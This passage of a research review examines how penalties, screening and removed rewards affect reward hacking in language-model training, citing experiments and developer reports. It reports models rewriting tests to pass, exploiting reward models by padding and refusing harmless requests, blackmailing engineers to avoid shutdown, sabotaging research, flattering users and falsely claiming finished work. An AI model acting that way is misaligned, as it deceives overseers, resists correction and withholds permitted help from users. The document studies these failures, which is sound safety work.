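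The gap in average reward between hacks and honest attempts may explain the difference. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hacks, a missed hack earns 1, and honest attempts earn 0.3 on average. If each caught hack earns −1, hacks average −0.6, well below honest attempts. If each caught hack earns 0, they average 0.2, only slightly below. Screening removes caught hacks from the update, so every remaining hack earns 1 and hacking grows, though more slowly than without a detector.

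The results for the judge fit this account. It caught about 85–95% of hacks during training but also flagged many answers that were not hacks. Penalising the answers it flagged still gave some protection, but two of the three runs that used it for screening learned to hack.

Overall accuracy did not reliably predict how well a penalty would work. Hacking stayed at 0% with a probe that was about 80% accurate, but averaged 15% with labels that were 90% accurate and had random errors, because hacking took over in one run.

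When detectors were inaccurate, penalties also harmed learning slightly more than screening did. Models trained with screening performed 2.3% better on the coding task than penalised ones at the same detector accuracy. A mistaken penalty can make correct code less likely, whereas mistaken screening only removes the example from training. However, in one failed run, screening dropped more than half of the answers, which gave the remaining hacks more influence on each update.

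With perfect labels, neither method had this drawback. Both produced better coding results than training without the loophole, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

### How large a penalty has to be

The follow-up repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and trained on the coding problems for 400 steps. A program earned 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, so a successful hack earned 3.5. Wong and colleagues tried penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for passing.

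The table shows the reward that a detected hack would receive under each fixed penalty. The last column shows the pass rate an honest program would need to match that reward on average, assuming that it always compiles and the detector never flags it.

| Penalty | Reward for a detected hack | Honest pass rate that earns the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% |
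| 6 | −2.5 | None: even a failure earns more |

The model initially solved about 20% of the problems, so honest attempts earned about 1.1 on average. With a penalty of 1.5, hacking would still earn more than that even if the detector caught every hack. The middle penalty, 3, cancels the reward for passing, so a detected hack earns the same as an honest program that compiles but fails. In this environment, that amounts to withholding reward, and only the largest penalty makes a detected hack earn less than an honest failure.

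The smallest penalty did not reduce hacking, but larger ones did. To compare the settings, Wong and colleagues divided the average penalty in the first 20 steps by the other rewards the model received. Higher ratios were associated with less hacking (correlation −0.65).

The researchers also tested a penalty that grew with the detector's score. When they doubled its weight, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only incorrect answers. Preventing a harmful behaviour this way also destroys the ability the training was meant to improve.

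Screening performed less well in the follow-up than it had with perfect labels. Some runs still learned to hack when a probe selected the answers to drop, and screening did not help when a judge selected them. Wong and colleagues nevertheless recommend screening over penalties when using a probe, because it puts less pressure on the model to change in ways that make the probe less reliable. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds more generally that a penalty affects only the behaviour that the detector catches.

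### Hacks that faded and returned

A behaviour can also lose its reward without any intervention, because it fails. Wu and Tang's *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, permission to rewrite the tests for programming problems. As in the follow-up, programs earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing.

Both models went through the same three phases in each of five runs. During roughly the first ten steps, the models rewrote the tests in many of their answers, but most of their programs failed the rewritten tests too and earned little reward. The models then shifted towards solving the problems honestly. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time so that any program would pass, and successful hacks soon dominated.

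The early attempts faded without a penalty because correct programs earned more. The later hacks were a different version of the behaviour that earned a high reward, so their growth does not mean that the low reward failed to reduce the first version. But the low reward did not remove the tendency to rewrite tests, and the models later found a version that worked.

Wu and Tang tested whether the return to hacking depended on the rewards for honest work. They limited the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update, with limits from 50 down to 10. Lower limits shortened the honest phase before hacking took over. In another test, they replaced the hard problems with easy ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking. These tests support the claim that a low reward reduces a behaviour only when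 something else earns more.

They then added a penalty based on each answer's internal activations. They first found a direction in these activations that corresponds to taking shortcuts, using pairs of sentences unrelated to coding. Each answer gets a score z, which measures how many standard deviations its activations lie above or below the group average in that direction. Answers below the average receive no penalty. For the others, Wu and Tang compared two formulas:

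subtracting: new reward = r − αz

scaling: new reward = r × (1 − α/(1 + e⁻ᶻ))

Here r is the original reward and α sets the strength of the penalty. Both formulas change the reward before GRPO compares the answers in a group, so the flagged answers get lower advantages.

The table applies these formulas to a successful hack worth 3.5 and gives the hacking rate after training Phi-4-mini.

| Method | New reward at z = 1 | New reward at z = 2 | Hacking after training |
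|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.5 | 3.5 | 99.9% |
| Scaling, α = 1 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 84.0% |
| Subtracting, α = 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 64.8% |
| Scaling, α = 2 | −1.62 | −2.67 | 24.9% |

Scaling with α at 1 withholds part of the reward but never makes it negative, while α at 2 turns the reward of every hack with an above-average score into a penalty. Hacking fell sharply between these settings but did not fall much further at higher values of α. This pattern is roughly what GRPO's normalisation would produce.

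The scaled penalty also preserved more coding ability. When evaluated without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the problems after training with the scaled penalty, compared with 1.2% after training without a penalty and 15.2% after training in an environment that never allowed access. Hacking also fell in the other models, from 78.9% to 15.1% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B.

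Some hacking may have survived because the score is relative to the group. If every answer in a group is a hack, only those with above-average scores receive a penalty, and the update favours the rest.

### Why removal is harder than prevention

These experiments applied the penalty from the start of reinforcement learning, before successful hacking had become common. Even an experiment that deliberately starts with contaminated training data may test prevention rather than unlearning. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models learned to solve arithmetic puzzles from 15,599 worked examples written by a stronger model. In about 1.2% of the examples, the stronger model cheated by changing the puzzle or its tests.

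The models still almost never hacked when reinforcement learning began. GRPO training then rewarded any answer that passed the tests, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually hacked in 96% of its answers. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero after training on the same examples. Although earlier training had taught the behaviour, it was still rare, so a penalty added at the start of reinforcement learning would have had to stop it from growing.

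Under GRPO, a penalty has no effect in a group that contains only hacks, so fewer groups can change the model once hacking is an established habit. For the version of Phi-4-mini that hacked in 99.9% of its answers, about 98% of groups of 16 would contain only hacks if the rate were the same on every problem. The remaining groups could still shift the model towards honest answers, but giving hacks zero reward would work just as well as penalising them if the honest answers earned 1.

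At a hacking rate of 79%, only about 2% of groups of 16 would contain nothing but hacks, so a penalty could break ties between hacks and honest failures in far more groups.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a harmful behaviour into a language model and then directly compared zero reward with negative reward. Such an experiment would need at least three reward levels to show a difference if it used GRPO with normalisation.

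### Removing the incentive for a learned hack

The closest comparison is in *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which started with models that had already learned to exploit a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. A reward model can favour features, such as length, that do not make an answer better. The exploits included padding answers with unnecessary text and refusing harmless requests.

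Beigi and colleagues first compared the model's answers before and after training to reconstruct the reward that explained how training had changed the model. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into simpler features, to split this reward into parts. Features that were unusually strong in known examples of hacking formed the hacking part, and the rest formed the clean part.

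One method removes the incentive by training on the clean part alone. Another also subtracts the hacking part:

reward = clean part − η × hacking part

The first method is the same as setting η to zero. A hacked response can still earn reward for its other qualities, so its total reward is not necessarily zero.

| Measure | Before correction | Incentive removed | Penalty subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
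| Refusals of harmless requests | 23.4% | 10.8% | 8.2% |
| Answers both longer and worse than an alternative | 42% | 21% | 16% |
| Reward model's score minus true reward | 1.86 | 0.62 | 0.41 |

Removing the incentive achieved 81% to 86% of the penalty's improvement on these measures. The model unlearned much of each habit without a penalty, presumably because other answers scored higher on the clean part. The penalty improved all three measures further, but Beigi and colleagues report no margins of error for this comparison, so the size of this extra gain is uncertain.

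The KL penalty may have contributed to the difference, because both methods used the already hacking model as the reference. If a padded answer and a concise one had the same clean reward, the KL term would favour keeping their relative odds from that model, and removing the incentive to pad would not change this. Subtracting the hacking part gives the padded answer a lower reward than the concise one.

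Both methods trained the model with PPO, so the comparison involves policy gradients. A third method also used PPO, but automatically adjusted the strength of the penalty until the hacking part fell below a limit. Its results were close to those of the fixed penalty, and it refused 8.8% of harmless requests.

The fourth method used ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It sampled 16 answers per prompt, selected the one with the best penalised reward, and trained the model to imitate it if its hacking part was small enough. This reduced refusals of harmless requests to 11.5%, almost as low as the rate after removing the incentive. The result shows that the model still produced clean answers that training could reinforce. The original model refused fewer than a quarter of harmless requests, so its habit of refusing was much weaker than the near-total hacking in some coding experiments.

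### Adding penalties as habits spread

Researchers can also add penalties midway through training, after a behaviour has become common. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) introduce Dynalize, a method for doing this, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a Qwen model with about 35 billion parameters on clinical counselling and creative writing, using reward models to score its responses.

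Every five steps, another language model checks 32 recent responses for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour, and it can add one new penalty. A judge checks every response against the active penalties and subtracts 0.5 from its reward for each pattern it finds. The system retires any penalty that no response triggers.

In the counselling task, Dynalize found 20 patterns over 200 steps. Common patterns became much less frequent once they were penalised, but the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end. Several rarer patterns disappeared within a few steps. One pattern was beginning replies with "Okay", which is harmless in a single reply but a problem when most replies do it. With the reward model alone, the share of replies that began this way rose from almost zero to about 60%. With Dynalize, it rose in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered the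 habit, and then fell.

By the end of training without penalties, more than 90% of counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 patterns, and the average reply showed more than four. Dynalize reduced that average to fewer than two. It also raised the final score on a separate counselling benchmark from 3.37 to 3.80, and the score on a writing benchmark from 54.8 to 60.5.

This is evidence that penalties can reduce habits that have already spread. But the comparison model was still rewarded for those habits, so the experiment does not show whether removing that reward would have been enough. The penalties also had to outweigh any reward the reward model still gave for each pattern. If it gave a reply an extra 0.5 for a pattern, one penalty would only cancel that extra reward.

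In a further test, Baldo and colleagues tried to correct the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs of replies in which the preferred reply showed none of the discovered patterns and the other showed at least one. They then trained a policy with the corrected reward model. Its benchmark score again rose and then fell while its reward kept rising, and most of the patterns it learned were new ones that the correction had not targeted.

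The disappearance of rare patterns is weaker evidence of removal than it seems. Each training step used 512 responses. If the responses were independent, a pattern with a probability of 0.1% would be missing from about 60% of batches, so the system could drop the penalty while the model still produced the pattern.

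## Developers' reports of tendencies that outlasted a change in training

Companies that sell language models sometimes publish accounts of an unwanted behaviour, how it arose and what they did about it. These accounts concern widely used commercial models, most of them far larger than those in the experiments above. They are weaker evidence about causes than the experiments, because the companies disclose only part of their training methods, often change several things at once and rarely train a comparison model without the changes. The companies also choose which of their own failures to describe.

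### Blackmail after safety training on chats

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested models from across the industry in fictional ethical dilemmas. Some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude 4, Anthropic's newest model family at the time, also did this despite its safety training.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or training in other skills might have taught it. Or safety training might never have covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 had used ordinary chats, but in the blackmail tests the model acted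 as an agent with software tools.

On this account, the blackmail survived because training never sampled it, so no reward or penalty could act on it directly.

The evidence against the other two explanations is less convincing. Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to several versions of a small Claude model, and every version's behaviour improved. But they used only training tasks that targeted harmlessness, so these runs could not show whether training on coding or other skills had encouraged the blackmail.

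The researchers have better evidence that pretraining matters. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the AI had a name other than Claude. The researchers suggest that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in science fiction often do. To change how a model expects AIs to behave, they trained it on invented stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. With a large set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and this training involved no reward or penalty.

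### What replaced the harmful answers

Kutasov and colleagues also trained directly against the behaviour. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to the test scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on those. Dropping the harmful answers and imitating the rest is close to training without a baseline and giving harmful answers a reward of zero.

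The table shows how often the model acted harmfully after each kind of fine-tuning, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, harmless answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, harmless answers that discuss ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
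| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the first set of harmless answers reduced harmful actions by only a third. For the second set, the researchers sampled answers with an extra instruction that encouraged ethical reasoning, then removed the instruction before training. The model then learned from answers that explained why the harmful option was wrong, whereas many of the earlier answers had ignored that option.

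A theory that gives each response its own logit cannot explain this difference, since both sets leave out the harmful answers and reinforce harmless ones. The difference probably arose because answers with explicit reasons carried over better to the test scenarios, which the model had not seen in training. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The comparison doesn't include a version that penalised the harmful answers, so it doesn't show how much a penalty would have added.

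They also tried choosing the training answers with the preference model that Anthropic used to score responses, but this worked even less well than the first set in the table. They believe the preference model, like Claude, was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in these situations. If the scoring model cannot reliably distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one, the reward gap between them may be close to zero.

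The last row of the table complicates the explanation that training failed because it used only chats. The advice data also consisted only of chats, in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant had no tools and took no action of its own. Yet training on this data reduced harmful actions as much as training on 28 times as many tokens of dilemmas like those in the tests. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, and without this step the rate of harmful actions was 19%. Chats can therefore change how a model behaves as an agent, but the effect depends heavily on what the answers contain.

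In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts (background instructions to the model) to their existing chat tasks, without changing the users' requests. The model never needed the tools. With these additions, its behaviour in the dilemma tests improved faster during reinforcement learning, though the researchers describe the difference as small but significant.

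Anthropic's released models show the limits of training a model on the situations used to test it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on the invented dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the dilemmas. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original tests. Its training also differed in several other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the dilemmas. In later work with a wider range of simulated deployments, Anthropic still found concerning behaviour by AI agents.

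### Goblins in ChatGPT

Unlike the blackmail, which apparently developed without a reward, ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors began with one. The habit appeared in late 2025. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew again with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI traced the tendency to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which it had trained using a reward for playful, nerdy language. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward tended to favour answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

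The spread of goblin mentions is an example of the covariance rule. Nobody meant to reward them, but they became more common because they tended to appear in answers that scored above average.

The reward applied only to training prompts that asked for the Nerdy personality, but creature words became more common by nearly the same proportion in answers to other prompts. Shared weights can produce this pattern. If an update raises the log-probability of "goblin" by the same amount in both contexts, its rate might grow from 1% to 3% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it.

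OpenAI says the habit can also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because developers often reuse answers from reinforcement learning as training examples. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The company identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. This drop is not evidence of unlearning, because users could no longer select the prompt that had produced most mentions of goblins. The company also removed the reward that favoured such words and filtered them out of its training data.

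These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these words.

The best explanation for GPT-5.5's habit is that other training data preserved it. If 2% of the examples in a fine-tuning set mention goblins, a model that imitates them well will mention goblins about 2% of the time. If later training neither penalizes these mentions nor gives them extra reward any longer, the rate will on average stay near 2%.

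GPT-5.5 is not a test of whether removing the reward alone would have been enough. OpenAI does not say how much of the model's training still used the old reward, and it gives no goblin rate for a model trained after the fixes. Because OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, a lower rate in a later model would not show which change caused it.

### Flattery in GPT-4o and GPT-5

In April 2025, an update to the GPT-4o model made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.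 OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

A simple calculation illustrates how a new reward can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.6 more than a flattering one, while user ratings give the flattering answer 0.5 more. If user ratings have weight w in the total reward and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the reward gap in favour of honesty is

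0.6(1 − w) − 0.5w = 0.6 − 1.1w

With a weight of 0.2 on user ratings, the gap is 0.38 and flattery becomes less common. Above a weight of about 0.55, the gap is negative and flattery becomes more common, even though the main signal scores it the same as before.

In this example, weakening the main signal without adding user ratings would only have slowed the decline of flattery, so something else must have favoured flattery for it to become more common. User ratings are the obvious candidate, but OpenAI has not published the weight given to each signal. OpenAI also says that the update changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data, and that these changes may have contributed.

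OpenAI responded to GPT-4o's flattery by first changing the system prompt and then restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Restoring older weights removes a habit without training the model to unlearn it. The episode is therefore evidence of how the flattery grew, but not of whether it would have faded once user ratings stopped counting toward the reward.

GPT-5 provides better evidence that training can reduce sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that trainers scored responses for sycophancy, in conversations similar to those of real users, and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better), GPT-5's fast model 0.052, and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early tests with real users, the fast model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users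 and 75% less often to paying users.

The comparison used the latest GPT-4o, not the update that OpenAI had withdrawn, so the improvement is more than a return to the situation before April. It fits the explanation that OpenAI reduced flattery by penalising it. OpenAI does not say whether the most flattering answers earned zero or a negative reward, but the average update is the same either way if the gap to honest answers is the same.

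GPT-5 is also a new model that differs from GPT-4o in much more than this reward. A version of GPT-5 trained without the sycophancy score would have been a better comparison, but OpenAI does not report one.

### False claims of finished work

The same system card describes how OpenAI rewarded the alternative to a bad habit. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 sometimes claimed to have completed tasks that it had not completed. OpenAI explains that reinforcement learning can teach this kind of deception because a false claim that fools the grader earns a high reward.

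The trainers of GPT-5's reasoning model built tasks that were partly or entirely impossible. Some coding tasks required network access that the model didn't have, some browsing tools returned only errors, and some questions referred to a missing image. The trainers rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task.

If a grader rewards only success, an honest admission of failure on an impossible task gets a reward of 0. A false claim of success that passes the grader 30% of the time, and gets a reward of 1 when it does, averages 0.3, so training favours the false claim. If honest admissions get a reward of 1 instead, they average 0.7 more than false claims, so training favours honesty without penalising false claims.

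The system card reports these rates of deceptive answers:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The decline in false claims is consistent with training having rewarded something else more. But OpenAI does not say how it scored the false claims, so a penalty may also have contributed.

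All three tests closely resemble the training tasks. OpenAI also used AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should decline to answer because they are unanswerable or based on a false premise. The improvement on that test was much smaller, with the GPT-5 model recognising 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3. The new honesty may have carried over only partly to situations that training did not sample, although AbstentionBench may also be a harder test.
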